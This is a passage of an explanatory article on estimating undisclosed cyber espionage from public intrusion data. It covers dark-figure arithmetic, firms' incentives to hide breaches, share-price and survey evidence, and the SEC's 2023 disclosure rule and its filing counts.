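# How to estimate undisclosed cyber espionage from the intrusions that become public

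## What a count of known intrusions leaves out

In cyber espionage, a state or someone acting for it breaks into computer systems to take information, usually without disrupting anything or demanding money. Targets include government departments, arms makers, telecoms companies and research laboratories. Several research groups keep public databases that cover such intrusions. The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database gathers possible events since 2014 from news articles and sites on the open and dark web, and researchers check each one. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) tracks operations with political implications in a similar way. Both depend on what others have already published. If a victim never noticed the intrusion, or noticed and said nothing, there is usually nothing to collect, so both databases undercount intrusions by an unknown amount.

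Criminologists, epidemiologists and ecologists have long estimated totals from partial counts, and some of their methods can be applied to intrusions. An analyst has to define what counts as a case before using any of them.

### Compromises, attempts and ransomware

A compromise is a successful intrusion, in which an outsider gains unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Failed attempts do not count. A large organisation may receive thousands of malicious emails and automated probes in a day, and counting them would show how hard attackers are trying rather than how often they get in.

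Existing records differ in what they count. EuRepoC defines an incident as a single successful technical breach, which is close to a compromise. *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) requires a discernible effect on the target, so the Maryland database includes a flood of traffic that knocks a website offline, even though nobody entered the victim's network. The telecoms company Verizon, in its yearly study of breaches, uses "breach" only for confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Under that rule, a spy who spent months inside a mail server and then wiped the logs has caused an incident but perhaps not a breach, because the victim can no longer confirm what the spy took. Police statistics can instead count too much, as in the FBI's older summary system, which counted attempted break-ins as burglaries along with completed ones (National Academies,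 *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement*, 2025).

Much of the public data on intrusions concerns crime for money, above all ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid, while spies do best if the victim never finds out. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, gives 2025 figures from the firm's investigations for clients. The attackers themselves told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, against 14% of all cases. The median time between an intruder's entry and its discovery (the "dwell time") was 122 days for espionage and 14 days across all investigations. Cases that involved BRICKSTORM, a piece of malware that gives intruders a hidden way back in, averaged 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, and a victim that does so will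 have lost the record of how such intruders got in by the time it starts looking.

The median of 122 days covers only intrusions that somebody detected. It excludes spies who have not been caught, so the true figure for espionage is probably higher.

### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for the number of cases missing from a count, which here means compromises. The dark rate is that number divided by the true total. In *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026) define the dark rate the same way for crime in general, and estimate it at about 99% for cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons. They also point out that a crime enters the records only if it is both committed and discovered. A rise in recorded cases can therefore mean more crime or better detection, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

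The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet faced this problem in 1831 when he studied French court records, because courts know of only some crimes out of an unknown total (*Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages*, English translation, Quetelet 1984). He assumed that the ratio of known offences to all offences stays nearly constant from year to year. If it does, the known figures rise and fall roughly in proportion to the total, and one can compare years without knowing the total. He expected the ratio to differ between crimes. He put it close to one for murder, since people rarely disappear unnoticed in a well-policed society, thought it might be lower for poisoning, and considered it very low for minor theft. His reasons included two that apply directly to espionage: some victims are reluctant to complain, and others do not know that anyone has wronged them.

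Later criminologists gave up the constant ratio. Haverkamp (2020), in *An Overview of the Research on the Dark Figure of Crime*, dates its refutation to the mid-twentieth century, when British and American researchers began to study the dark figure directly. There was never much reason to assume a constant ratio for intrusions, because a new disclosure law or a better detection tool can change the known share within a year or two, even if the spies' activity stays the same.

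Haverkamp also separates a relative dark figure, which surveys of victims and offenders can reveal, from an absolute one, which surveys miss because the people involved did not recognise the offence, have forgotten it or will not talk about it. An anonymous survey might uncover spying that a company has kept quiet about, but not spying the company is unaware of.

The dark figure depends on which count one has in mind, because each count misses different cases. The American sociologists Biderman and Reiss made this point in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (1967), when victim surveys were new. They argued that which crimes a new method selects matters more than how many it uncovers. Counts of intrusions also depend on how events are selected. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024) lists 63 operations for that month against a monthly average of 48. It attributes the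 recent jump mainly to the project's decision to record, from March 2023, every attack on critical infrastructure, whether or not it had a political or governmental connection. The Maryland team began in 2025 to search a news-monitoring service that covers more than 60 languages, so Harry and colleagues mark which method found each event to let users allow for the break. Searching in more languages will find more of the intrusions that reach the news, but not those that never do, which probably include most of the espionage.

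### From intrusion to publicity

If a state-backed group gets into a manufacturer's mail server and nobody notices, the intrusion never enters any record. Detection is the first stage at which cases drop out of the count, and for espionage it may well be where the most are lost.

The manufacturer's own staff may notice the intrusion, or a security firm or the police may notice it and tell the manufacturer. Outside bodies were the first to alert the victim in 34% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Once the manufacturer knows, it has to decide whom to tell. In *The Scope of the Problem*, a comment for the Council on Foreign Relations on a US counterintelligence report, Segal gives fear of lawsuits and of damage to reputation as reasons why companies keep a detected intrusion quiet.

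The manufacturer may also report to an authority in confidence. The government then has the case on file and may count it, unnamed, in an official total, but the public cannot look it up. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) depicts the same sequence for personal data breaches as an iceberg with four levels, from undetected at the bottom to public at the top.

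The victim can disclose an intrusion, but so can a journalist, a security firm that publishes its research, or a government that accuses another government. EuRepoC's *Codebook 1.2* (2023) has a field for who first disclosed each incident, so users can separate these routes. Ransomware attackers often disclose their own attacks. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, note that these groups mostly identify themselves while extorting their victims. Spies have no such motive to reveal themselves. Disclosure also doesn't always follow detection by the victim, since a security firm can publish evidence of an intrusion before the victim has found it.

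Finally, some cases will become public but have not yet. The median time to discovery is 122 days, and investigation and legal advice take more time, so many intrusions from the second half of a year cannot appear in that year's count. The dates in the record can hide this delay, because when a source gives no date for an event, Harry and colleagues enter the date of the news article, which makes an old intrusion look new.

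### The arithmetic

Three probabilities describe this path. The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that the victim learns of a compromise, by its own means or from someone else. The disclosure rate, *s*, is the share of detected compromises that the victim makes public. The publicity probability, *q*, is the chance that a compromise becomes public by any route. If there are *N* compromises in all, then

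expected public cases = *N* × *q*

and the multiplier that leads back from the public cases to the total is 1/*q*.

The victim's own route contributes *d* × *s*, because the victim has to find out before it can disclose. Let *e* be the chance that outsiders expose a compromise that the victim has not disclosed. Then

*q* = *d* × *s* + (1 − *d* × *s*) × *e*

An invented example shows the sizes involved. Spies carry out 100 compromises. Victims detect half of them (*d* = 0.5) and make public a tenth of what they detect (*s* = 0.1), and outsiders expose nothing (*e* = 0). Then *q* is 0.05, the expected number of public cases is 5 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose also that victims report 20 of the cases to an authority, including the 5 that they make public. The same 100 compromises now have three dark figures:

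| Count | Cases in it | Dark figure | Dark rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises that victims detected | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2 |
| Reports to an authority | 20 | 80 | 80% | 5 |
| Public cases | 5 | 95 | 95% | 20 |

Applying a multiplier of 20 to an authority's count of 20 reports gives an estimate of 400 compromises when there were 100.

A little exposure by outsiders changes the answer a good deal. If *e* is 0.05 instead of zero, *q* nearly doubles, to 0.0975, and about 10 cases become public. An analyst who knew only the victims' behaviour and kept the multiplier of 20 would estimate a total of about 195. This matters more for espionage than it might for other crimes, because victims disclose so little that exposure by outsiders can account for much of *q*.

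The public count also can't be used to estimate *d* and *s* separately. Victims who detect a tenth of compromises and disclose half of those produce the same 5 cases as victims who detect half and disclose a tenth, though the first group needs better detection and the second needs disclosure rules. The 5 is also only an average. If each of the 100 compromises becomes public or stays hidden independently of the others, the standard deviation of the public count is about 2.2, so 3 or 7 public cases would be unremarkable. Multiplying those counts by 20 would give estimated totals of 60 and 140.

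Quetelet observed that the known share differs between crimes. It also differs between types of intrusion, so a multiplier calculated from a mixture of types can be wrong for espionage. If the example also included 100 ransomware compromises with a *q* of 0.4, 45 of the 200 compromises would be public, and the multiplier for the mixture would be about 4.4. Multiplying the 5 public espionage cases by 4.4 would give 22 compromises, less than a quarter of the true number.

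### One supplier, fifty customers

So far *N* has been a number that one could in principle count, but it is often not obvious how. Suppose spies break into a company that runs software for fifty customers, and the break-in exposes all fifty. This could be counted as one compromise or as fifty-one.

If a compromise means unauthorised access to an organisation's own systems, the number of compromises in a supplier breach depends on which systems the spies entered. Spies who only copy fifty customers' files from the supplier's servers have compromised one organisation, although fifty others lost data. If they also use the supplier's access to enter the customers' own systems, the count is fifty-one. Both patterns appear among the criminal cases from 2025 that Bendiek and colleagues describe. In August, intruders breached Miljödata, which provides systems to Swedish municipalities, and the effects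 reached around 200 municipalities and regions, but this looks like one compromise. The Salesloft Drift case looks like dozens, because the attackers misused access tokens, a kind of digital key, issued by a business application to breach dozens of large organisations, including Cisco and FedEx. Public accounts often contain too little detail to determine which pattern a case fits.

Record keepers disagree on how to count an incident with several victims. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that tracks breaches of personal data, counts an attack through a supplier as a single attack on the company that lost control of the information. VERIS, the scheme that Verizon uses to record incidents, allows one primary victim per record. Spitler (2017), in *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us*, gives the example of a dental office whose infected computer leaks its banking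 password, which thieves then use at the bank. Researchers enter this as two linked records. Spitler accepts that people may apply the scheme differently, provided each does so consistently. The National Academies ask whether it is fair to treat the holder of the data as the only victim when a breach affects thousands or millions of people.

Counting affected targets instead of operations can reverse a trend. EuRepoC's operations against targets in the EU fell from 211 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, as Bendiek and colleagues report, while the number of targets they affected rose from 357 to 388. In the United States, the Identity Theft Resource Center's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) lists 79 supply-chain attacks and 690 affected entities for the first half of 2025. Over the full year, according to HIPAA Journal, the number of affected entities rose from 660 to 1,251, while the number of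 attacks rose by one. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lets users count either way, because it includes one file with a row for each incident and another organised by affected entity.

An estimate of a hidden total has to use the same unit throughout. Suppose spies compromise a supplier and all fifty of its customers, and only five customers announce it. If the unit is the organisation, 5 of 51 compromises are public, so the dark figure is 46 and the multiplier is about 10. If the unit is the event, the one event is public, so the dark figure is zero and the multiplier is 1. Applying a disclosure rate from a survey of organisations to a database of events mixes the two units, and the mistake can't be detected from the result. The fifty-one compromises are also not independent. One customer's announcement can lead reporters to the supplier and from there to the other customers,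 so cases that share a supplier tend to become public together or stay hidden together. The public count therefore varies much more from year to year than it would for the same number of separate intrusions.

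## Why espionage victims stay silent

Suppose a maker of aircraft parts finds that a foreign intelligence service has been copying designs from its servers for six months. Unless an outsider exposes the compromise, the firm decides whether the case becomes public. Such decisions determine the disclosure rate, *s*, and may also determine which kinds of case become public.

### The costs of telling and of silence

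Announcing a breach can lower a firm's share price, drive customers away and lead regulators to investigate. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, point out that litigation follows almost every known data breach in the United States, so a firm that keeps a breach secret avoids the lawsuits. According to Chen et al., the credit bureau Equifax paid more than $650 million for security repairs, lawyers and liability after its 2017 breach, though it would have had to pay for some of the repairs even if the breach had stayed secret. Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,003 companies by Germany's digital industry association, puts a year's losses from theft, industrial espionage and sabotage at €211 billion or more, including €34.9 billion from legal disputes and €21.1 billion from damage to reputation.

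Announcing an intrusion also alerts the spies. If investigators have found only two of the spies' three ways into the network, the spies may switch to the third and delete what evidence they can. This risk is highest in the first weeks of the investigation and mostly disappears once the firm has shut the spies out.

Against all this stands the risk of being found out. Let *e* again be the chance that outsiders expose a compromise the victim has not disclosed. Silence is then the cheaper course whenever

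cost of telling > *e* × cost of being found out

If disclosing an intrusion costs a firm $10 million and the chance of exposure, *e*, is 5%, the firm gains by disclosing only if exposure would cost it more than $200 million. Few boards will calculate this explicitly, but it shows why even a heavy penalty for concealment deters little when exposure is rare.

### What sets espionage apart

Laws on data breaches mostly protect people whose personal details have leaked. California, for example, requires companies to notify those people, and to notify the state's attorney general if there are more than 500 of them. A turbine design or source code isn't personal data, so its theft usually triggers no such duty. Rules such as the SEC's 2023 one may still require a listed company to tell investors, but only if it judges the incident material. Materiality is hard to judge when knowledge is stolen.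 Johansmeyer (2025), in *Insuring the Unseen*, notes that the use of stolen intellectual property can have effects for several years, and that victims may never fully recognise them. A firm that can't put a figure on its loss can conclude in reasonably good faith that the loss is immaterial.

Espionage also leaves systems working, whereas ransomware locks screens and halts production, so staff and customers notice. Sussman (2026), in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?*, describes gangs that now approach the IT team discreetly and sell confidentiality along with data recovery, and others that threaten to inform regulators. Both tactics give the criminals some control over whether the case becomes public. Spies want silence as much as the victim does, which keeps *e* low.

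Insurance may add to the difference in reporting between ransomware and espionage victims. Johansmeyer argues that economic cyber espionage is largely uninsured because insurers need damage they can quantify. A ransomware victim that wants to claim must at least tell its insurer, while an espionage victim has less to claim for. Insurance probably has little effect on reports to anyone else, since *When do businesses report cybercrime?* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) found no association between holding cyber insurance and reporting an incident.

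Police or intelligence agencies may also ask the victim to keep quiet so that they can watch the intruder or protect their own sources. How often they ask is unknown, but they are involved in many cases. Bitkom reports that among German firms that had learned something about who attacked them or from where, 50% had information from the authorities, up from 24% two years earlier. A firm that learned about the spy from an intelligence agency may not feel free to disclose what the agency said.

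### Evidence from share prices

Amir, Levi and Livne looked for signs of concealment in the stock market. They sorted 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015 by how each became known. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, which the researchers call withheld, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider, such as a customer or the hackers themselves, revealed it. Outsiders also revealed the remaining 86 attacks, but in those cases the company either said the attack was immaterial or ignored the reports.

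They then measured each company's share price against the market, from one trading day before the news to 3 and to 30 trading days after it.

| Group | Attacks | Change after 3 days | Change after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then exposed | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Called immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Only the falls for withheld attacks are statistically significant. The researchers conclude that managers disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones.

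Their explanation comes from a model that the accounting theorist Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors know that a silent company may be hiding something, and they mark its shares down a little for that. Say they put the chance at 10% and expect a hidden attack to cost 5% of the share price. Silence then already costs the company 0.5%. A manager who knows of an attack that would take 0.3% off the price does better to announce it, because the announcement removes the suspicion of something worse. If the attack would take off 3%, the manager does better to say nothing. The threshold between the two is

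threshold = *P* × average loss from a hidden attack

where *P* is the chance, in investors' minds, that the company is hiding an attack.

Amir and colleagues solve the equation for *P*. They use the 3.56% fall as the loss from a hidden attack. For the threshold, they assume that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, which makes it twice the average loss, or 1.44%. *P* is then 1.44 / 3.56, or about 40%. They interpret this to mean that a company discloses an attack once investors see a 40% chance that one has happened. Since investors seldom suspect that much, the researchers think voluntary disclosure is rare.

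The 40% figure describes what investors believe when managers decide to disclose an attack. It isn't the share of attacks that companies disclose, so multiplying known cases by 2.5 to estimate the total would be an error.

Other patterns in the data fit the idea that managers weigh the chance of exposure and their own interests. Companies that withheld attacks were followed by fewer stock analysts (9.9 on average, against 14.1) and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Companies whose top executives' pay in stock was above the median withheld 33% of attacks, against 23% at other companies. The same researchers later examined share dealing around 192 attacks, in a study summarised on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They found that top officers tended to sell shares before news of a withheld attack came out, but found no such selling before voluntary disclosures.

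### Are the hidden attacks really worse?

A withheld attack enters this sample only if somebody exposes it, and large attacks are probably exposed more often than small ones. The 47 attacks in the sample may therefore be worse than those that stayed hidden. Amir and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing their cases with Verizon's much larger anonymous totals, industry by industry. By that comparison, about 38% of breaches in the information industry had become public, roughly eight times the average rate. The correction changed their results little, but it adjusts only for differences between industries. The bias remains if severe attacks are exposed more often than minor ones within an industry.

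Exposure may also deepen the fall in share price, because investors who learn that managers hid one problem will wonder about others. For 38 companies that later published the cost of the attack in dollars, the researchers could separate the effect of withholding from the damage done by the attack. Over the short window, withheld attacks reduced share value by about 2.3 percentage points beyond the reported damage, though the result is only marginally significant. A second method, which used the stricter disclosure laws of some US states to isolate the effect of withholding, estimated that effect at +20 points over the short window and −12 over the long one. The researchers conclude from this that withholding does no harm in itself, but the two estimates are too far apart to settle the question.

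The way they sorted the cases matters more, I think, than either of these problems.

Mild attacks that outsiders revealed went into the "immaterial" group, while mild attacks that companies disclosed stayed in the disclosed group. Combining the two groups, of 47 and 86 attacks, gives an average fall of about 0.64% over 30 days, slightly less than the 0.72% for disclosed attacks alone. On a ten-point severity index, the immaterial attacks average 3.1, the disclosed ones 4.3 and the withheld ones 4.9. Companies may therefore be staying silent about trivial attacks because nobody requires them to speak, and about grave ones because speaking is expensive. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, adds that companies most often cite immateriality as their reason for silence, but that the true reason is probably fear of litigation.

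Two measures of severity that don't depend on share prices are consistent with the main result. Withheld attacks score higher on the index, and the damage companies reported averaged 1.8% of their market value for withheld attacks, against 0.6% for disclosed ones. But the damage figures come from only 13 withheld and 19 disclosed cases, and neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

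The 40% estimate is even weaker. Its numerator includes a 0.72% fall in share prices that may be due to chance. The researchers give a minimum of 20%, and get 69% when they use reported damage instead of share prices. After adjusting for company size, they find falls of 1.04% and 2.98%, which give 70% by the same formula. An earlier version by Amir and Levi, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, put the fall for withheld attacks at about 2.6%.

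In 206 of the 276 attacks, the intruders got at confidential records such as card numbers or medical files, so this isn't a sample of espionage either. The researchers put theft of intellectual property in the same category as attacks that knock services offline, so their results can't show how companies treat stolen designs. Their model does suggest that companies are more likely to stay silent about such thefts than about other attacks. It predicts more silence where investors suspect less, and investors have little reason to suspect a theft that leaves no visible trace.

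### What firms and their staff tell surveys

The security company Bitdefender surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in 2026, and about half had experienced a breach or other incident in the previous year. Of these, Sussman reports, 55.2% said someone had asked them to keep a breach confidential even though it should have been disclosed. The figure was 57.6% in 2025 and 42% in 2023. In the 2025 round, according to Bitdefender, 69% of top executives had received such an instruction, compared with 46% of mid-level managers. Some respondents may have refused, so these percentages measure pressure to stay silent and do not directly estimate *s*.

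Security leaders sometimes don't tell their own executives about an incident. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 2025 survey by the security company VikingCloud, in which 48% of cybersecurity leaders had not told their executives or board about a "material" incident in the past year. They most often cited fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public (44%) and fear of a punitive response from their superiors (40%). IT Brew's *Nearly half of cyber leaders claim they’ve hidden a material cybersecurity incident* (2025) reports that the sample was 200 people of director rank or higher, and that 72% of the businesses were in the United States. Of those who had withheld an incident, 86% had done so more than once. Lawyers cited in SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports* cautioned that VikingCloud didn't give the size of the companies or say whether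 the SEC's rules applied to the respondents.

A security team may not tell its own board about a compromise. The compromise still counts as detected, so the team's silence lowers *s*, the share of detected intrusions that are disclosed. But a researcher who interviews board members will record the case as undetected and underestimate *d*, the share of intrusions that victims detect.

Kemp and colleagues used a larger and more careful source, the British government's yearly survey of cyber breaches. They pooled the 2018 to 2020 rounds to get 1,965 businesses with at least one incident. Of these, 39.5% had told someone outside the firm about their most disruptive incident, and 8.0% had told a public authority. Firms most often told a hired security provider, and public declarations made up 0.07% of the breakdown of whom firms had told. The share that tells anyone outside the firm seems to have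 changed little since then. The law firm Slaughter and May puts it at under 40% in the 2025 survey.

The worst incident for more than half of these businesses was a fraudulent email, which may have been only an attempt. Businesses have little reason to announce that, so the 0.07% is almost no evidence about spying. Kemp and colleagues review earlier research that gives other reasons for not reporting, including small losses, doubts about what the police can do, fear of embarrassment and a preference for settling the matter privately.

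Kemp and colleagues also found that businesses were more likely to report incidents that had harmed them. The two studies looked at reports to different audiences, which helps explain why this looks like the opposite of what Amir and colleagues found. A small business whose computers have stopped working calls its IT provider because it needs help, whereas a listed company gets no help from telling investors. Both findings suggest that espionage victims tend to stay silent, since there is seldom an immediate disruption to fix and the eventual loss may be large.

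In Bitkom's survey, 671 German firms were sure they had suffered theft, espionage or sabotage in the past year, and 37% of them traced at least one incident to a foreign intelligence service, up from 7% in 2023. That would be about 250 firms, although they relied largely on their own log files to identify the culprit, and some incidents were physical. Bitkom doesn't report how many of these firms went public. Another 29% of all the firms surveyed only suspected that they had been hit, and a firm in that position may feel it has nothing definite to announce.

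Like other victim surveys, all of these can miss incidents that respondents conceal, a limitation that the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* acknowledges in its own results. A firm that hides espionage from its shareholders may also hide it from an interviewer.

### Reasons to speak first, and reasons to wait

Some firms may do better by disclosing. In Amir and colleagues' sample, the shares of companies that waited at least two weeks to announce an attack did no worse than those of companies that announced sooner. When outsiders exposed an attack that the company had known about for more than two weeks, its shares fell by 4.83%. There were only 20 delayed announcements and 30 such exposures, and companies choose which attacks to announce, so the gap overstates what a given company would save by disclosing. Even so, investors seem to punish concealment more than delay.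 A firm may also want to warn others or put pressure on a government, as Google did in 2010 when it disclosed the intrusions known as Operation Aurora.

Victims can also have good reasons to wait. A firm needs time to find out what the intruder took and to close every way in, and an early announcement can spoil the investigation. After a breach of 77 million PlayStation accounts in 2011, Sony said it had delayed its announcement briefly to repair security flaws. Amir and colleagues accept such reasons for a delay of a few days but find them less plausible as the weeks pass. US law-enforcement agencies can require a company to stay silent while they investigate, but Amir and colleagues found no such request in any of their 47 withheld cases. These requests may be more common in espionage cases, where the public would be less likely to hear of them.

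The count depends on whether victims eventually disclose intrusions. A firm that waits three months for its investigators before speaking only delays the report, but a case will never be counted if the firm still has nothing to gain from disclosing it after the intruder has gone.

### When the worst cases are the best hidden

If firms hide serious compromises more often than minor ones, the known cases understate how severe compromises are as well as how many occur. Suppose spies carry out 100 compromises. Eighty cost the victim $1 million each and 20 cost $10 million each, for a total of $280 million. If a fifth of the smaller ones and a twentieth of the larger ones become public, the public sees 16 small cases and 1 large one, with total losses of $26 million.

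An analyst who knew the correct overall multiplier, 100/17 or about 5.9, would get the number of compromises right. But multiplying the known losses by the same figure would give $153 million, little more than half the true amount. Large cases would appear to be 6% of compromises when they are 20%.

Separate multipliers for small and large cases (5 and 20) would fix this on average, but the estimate for large cases would rest on a single public case. If each of the 20 large cases independently has a 1-in-20 chance of becoming public, there is a 36% chance that none does. The analyst would then have no large cases to multiply and might conclude that large losses don't occur.

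Amir and colleagues think selective disclosure has biased research on share prices. Most earlier studies relied on attacks that companies had disclosed themselves, and several found that attacks hardly affect a company's value. If companies mainly disclose the milder attacks, those studies understate the damage.

Exposure by outsiders can bias the known cases in the opposite direction. Journalists and security firms have more reason to publish a dramatic intrusion than a dull one, so the cases they reveal may be more serious than average. Known cases come from both victims and outsiders, so the direction of the overall bias depends on how many came from each.

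## What the SEC's 2023 disclosure rule changed

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents within days of judging them material. Companies do this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form they use to announce important events between regular reports. The requirement took effect for most companies on 18 December 2023. The rule was meant to raise *s*, the share of detected compromises that victims make public. It does little to raise *d*, because a company has nothing to report until it detects the intrusion.

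### From guidance to a duty

The SEC had issued guidance on the subject twice before. In 2011 its staff advised that no existing requirement mentioned cybersecurity, but that several might still oblige a company to disclose an incident, for instance when silence would make its other statements misleading. In 2018 the Commission expanded on this advice and warned about insiders trading shares before an incident becomes public. Neither document created a specific duty to report an incident or set a deadline. Companies that reported incidents typically did so in their annual reports. The evidence of concealment that Amir and colleagues found comes mostly from the years when the 2011 guidance was in effect.

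When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) argued that companies were still disclosing too little. Its staff had seen press reports of incidents that the victims' filings left out. One commenter on the draft disagreed, citing a 2022 study in which less than 1% of breaches were material and arguing that existing disclosures already matched that share. If the study is right, more than 99% of breaches would fall outside Item 1.05 even with perfect compliance, and the multiplier from filings to breaches would exceed 100.

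### What triggers a filing

The rule covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC. Smaller companies got an extra 180 days to comply, until June 2024, but no exemption. Foreign companies listed in the United States only have to report material incidents that they disclose or publicise elsewhere. Private companies, universities and government departments are not covered unless they also have to file these reports, so the rule misses many of the organisations that spies target.

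Under the rule, an incident includes any unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality of information on a company's systems, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*. Spies therefore cause an incident when they copy files, even if they damage nothing. The company must then judge whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important when deciding whether to invest.

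The SEC rejected some commenters' proposals to set a disclosure threshold in dollars or as a share of revenue. Companies have to weigh harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness along with the financial loss, so the theft of a turbine design could in principle require disclosure. But the company makes that judgement itself, on evidence that outsiders can't see.

The four business days run from this judgement, not from discovery. Suppose the aircraft-parts maker is listed in the United States and, after finding the intruders, spends three weeks working out what they copied. If it decides on a Monday that the theft is material, it must file by Friday. If it decides that the theft is immaterial, it need not file. The SEC tried to prevent stalling by requiring companies to reach the judgement "without unreasonable delay". A company would break this requirement if its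 board committee put off meeting past the usual time, or if it rewrote its procedures to slow the decision. A company that is honestly unsure what the intruders took can take longer to decide, but it can't wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it says so and files an amendment later. The 2022 draft would have required more, including whether the intruders had stolen or altered data. Some commenters also wanted companies to report losses of intellectual property. The SEC dropped the data requirement and left companies to decide whether a theft matters enough to mention. Researchers can't assume that nothing was stolen just because a filing doesn't mention theft.

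The final rule also has no exemption for incidents on a supplier's systems. Depending on the circumstances, the supplier, the customer, both or neither may have to file. One intrusion can therefore produce several filings, so an analyst using this data again has to choose whether to count events or organisations.

### The national-security delay

Several industry associations warned that a public filing could alert intruders that they had been discovered. One pointed out that intelligence agencies sometimes want to keep such a discovery secret. The SEC accepted that some of this risk would remain and decided that investors' need for the information justified it. It allowed one exception, for national security and public safety.

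A company may postpone its filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to either and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days from the date when the filing was due, and the Attorney General can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances a further 60 days are available, for national security only. That makes 120 days, after which the SEC would have to grant any further relief by a special order. Other agencies can ask the Attorney General to act but can't grant a delay themselves, and an ordinary police investigation isn't enough. (Telecoms companies have a separate, much shorter delay when a breach involves certain customer records.)

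F5, a US maker of networking equipment, used the delay provision in 2025. It learned on 9 August that a state-backed group had got into its systems, and the Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September. F5 disclosed the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it. The intruders had taken source code and information about security flaws that F5 had not yet made public, so an early announcement could have put its customers at risk. AT&T also received delays before disclosing in July 2024 that hackers had stolen records of its customers' calls and texts.

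For a count of compromises, a delay like F5's only moves a case to a later month.

### The move to voluntary filings

Companies quickly began using the new item, often before they knew whether they had to. By 28 March 2024, 11 companies had used it, according to *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), an early review by the US law firm Debevoise. The Society for Corporate Governance (2024) noted that nine of the 11 did not identify a material impact, and suggested that they might be volunteering immaterial incidents, misapplying the rule or using a different standard of materiality.

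On 21 May 2024 Gerding, the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 of Form 8-K only for cyber incidents they had judged material (Gerding 2024, *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). If they had judged an incident immaterial or had not yet decided, they could report it under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which covers other events a company chooses to announce. Gerding stressed that voluntary reports were still welcome. A company that later found the incident to be material would have to file again under Item 1.05. The statement had no legal force, but SEC staff followed it with 14 letters to companies about their filings over the next two months.

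Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) shows how fast companies adapted. Seventeen companies had filed under Item 1.05 before the statement, and only nine more did between then and the end of 2024. The number of companies filing under Item 8.01 rose from six earlier in 2024 to 28 after the statement. Only two of the first 17 companies to file under Item 1.05 identified a material impact in their initial filing, compared with five of the later nine.

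Companies seem to have kept disclosing at about the same pace after the statement, but under a different heading. Disclosures under Item 1.05 fell from more than three companies a month to little more than one. Across both items, the rate was about four and a half companies a month before the statement and about the same after it, with the three companies that used both items counted once.

Published totals differ mainly because their compilers count different things. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) starts its count in April 2024 and covers both items. Block's *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) counts individual filings under Item 1.05. The most recent figures come from Debevoise's May 2026 tracker, as reported by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

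| Source | Period | Unit | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise | 18 December 2023 to 28 March 2024 | Companies | 11 | not given |
| Debevoise | 18 December 2023 to end of 2024 | Companies | 26 | 34 |
| Greenberg Traurig | April 2024 to early 2025 | Companies | 15 | 26 |
| Block | To 12 November 2025 | Filings | 54, from 36 companies | not counted |
| ComplianceHub.Wiki, citing Debevoise | 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2026 | Companies | 29 | 50 |

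Five companies in the last row used both items, so the row covers 74 companies in total. That total is hard to reconcile with Block's count of 36 companies six months earlier, though different rules about which filings qualify may explain the gap. The law firm Paul Hastings, which also reviewed the first year, counted 75 filings from 48 companies and reported a 60% rise in disclosures. There are more filings than companies because a company can file more than once about one incident. By the end of 2024, half of Debevoise's 26 companies had filed at least one amendment.

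All these totals are small compared with the several thousand companies the rule covers. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) describes far fewer filings than one might have expected given the growth in ransomware and other attacks, and little detail in those filings.

### The espionage cases

Only six of the 26 companies in Debevoise's count identified a suspected attacker, by name or by type. Three of the six initially suspected a state. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which filed within a week of each other in January 2024, both named Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The third, the health insurer UnitedHealth, later attributed its attack to a ransomware gang.

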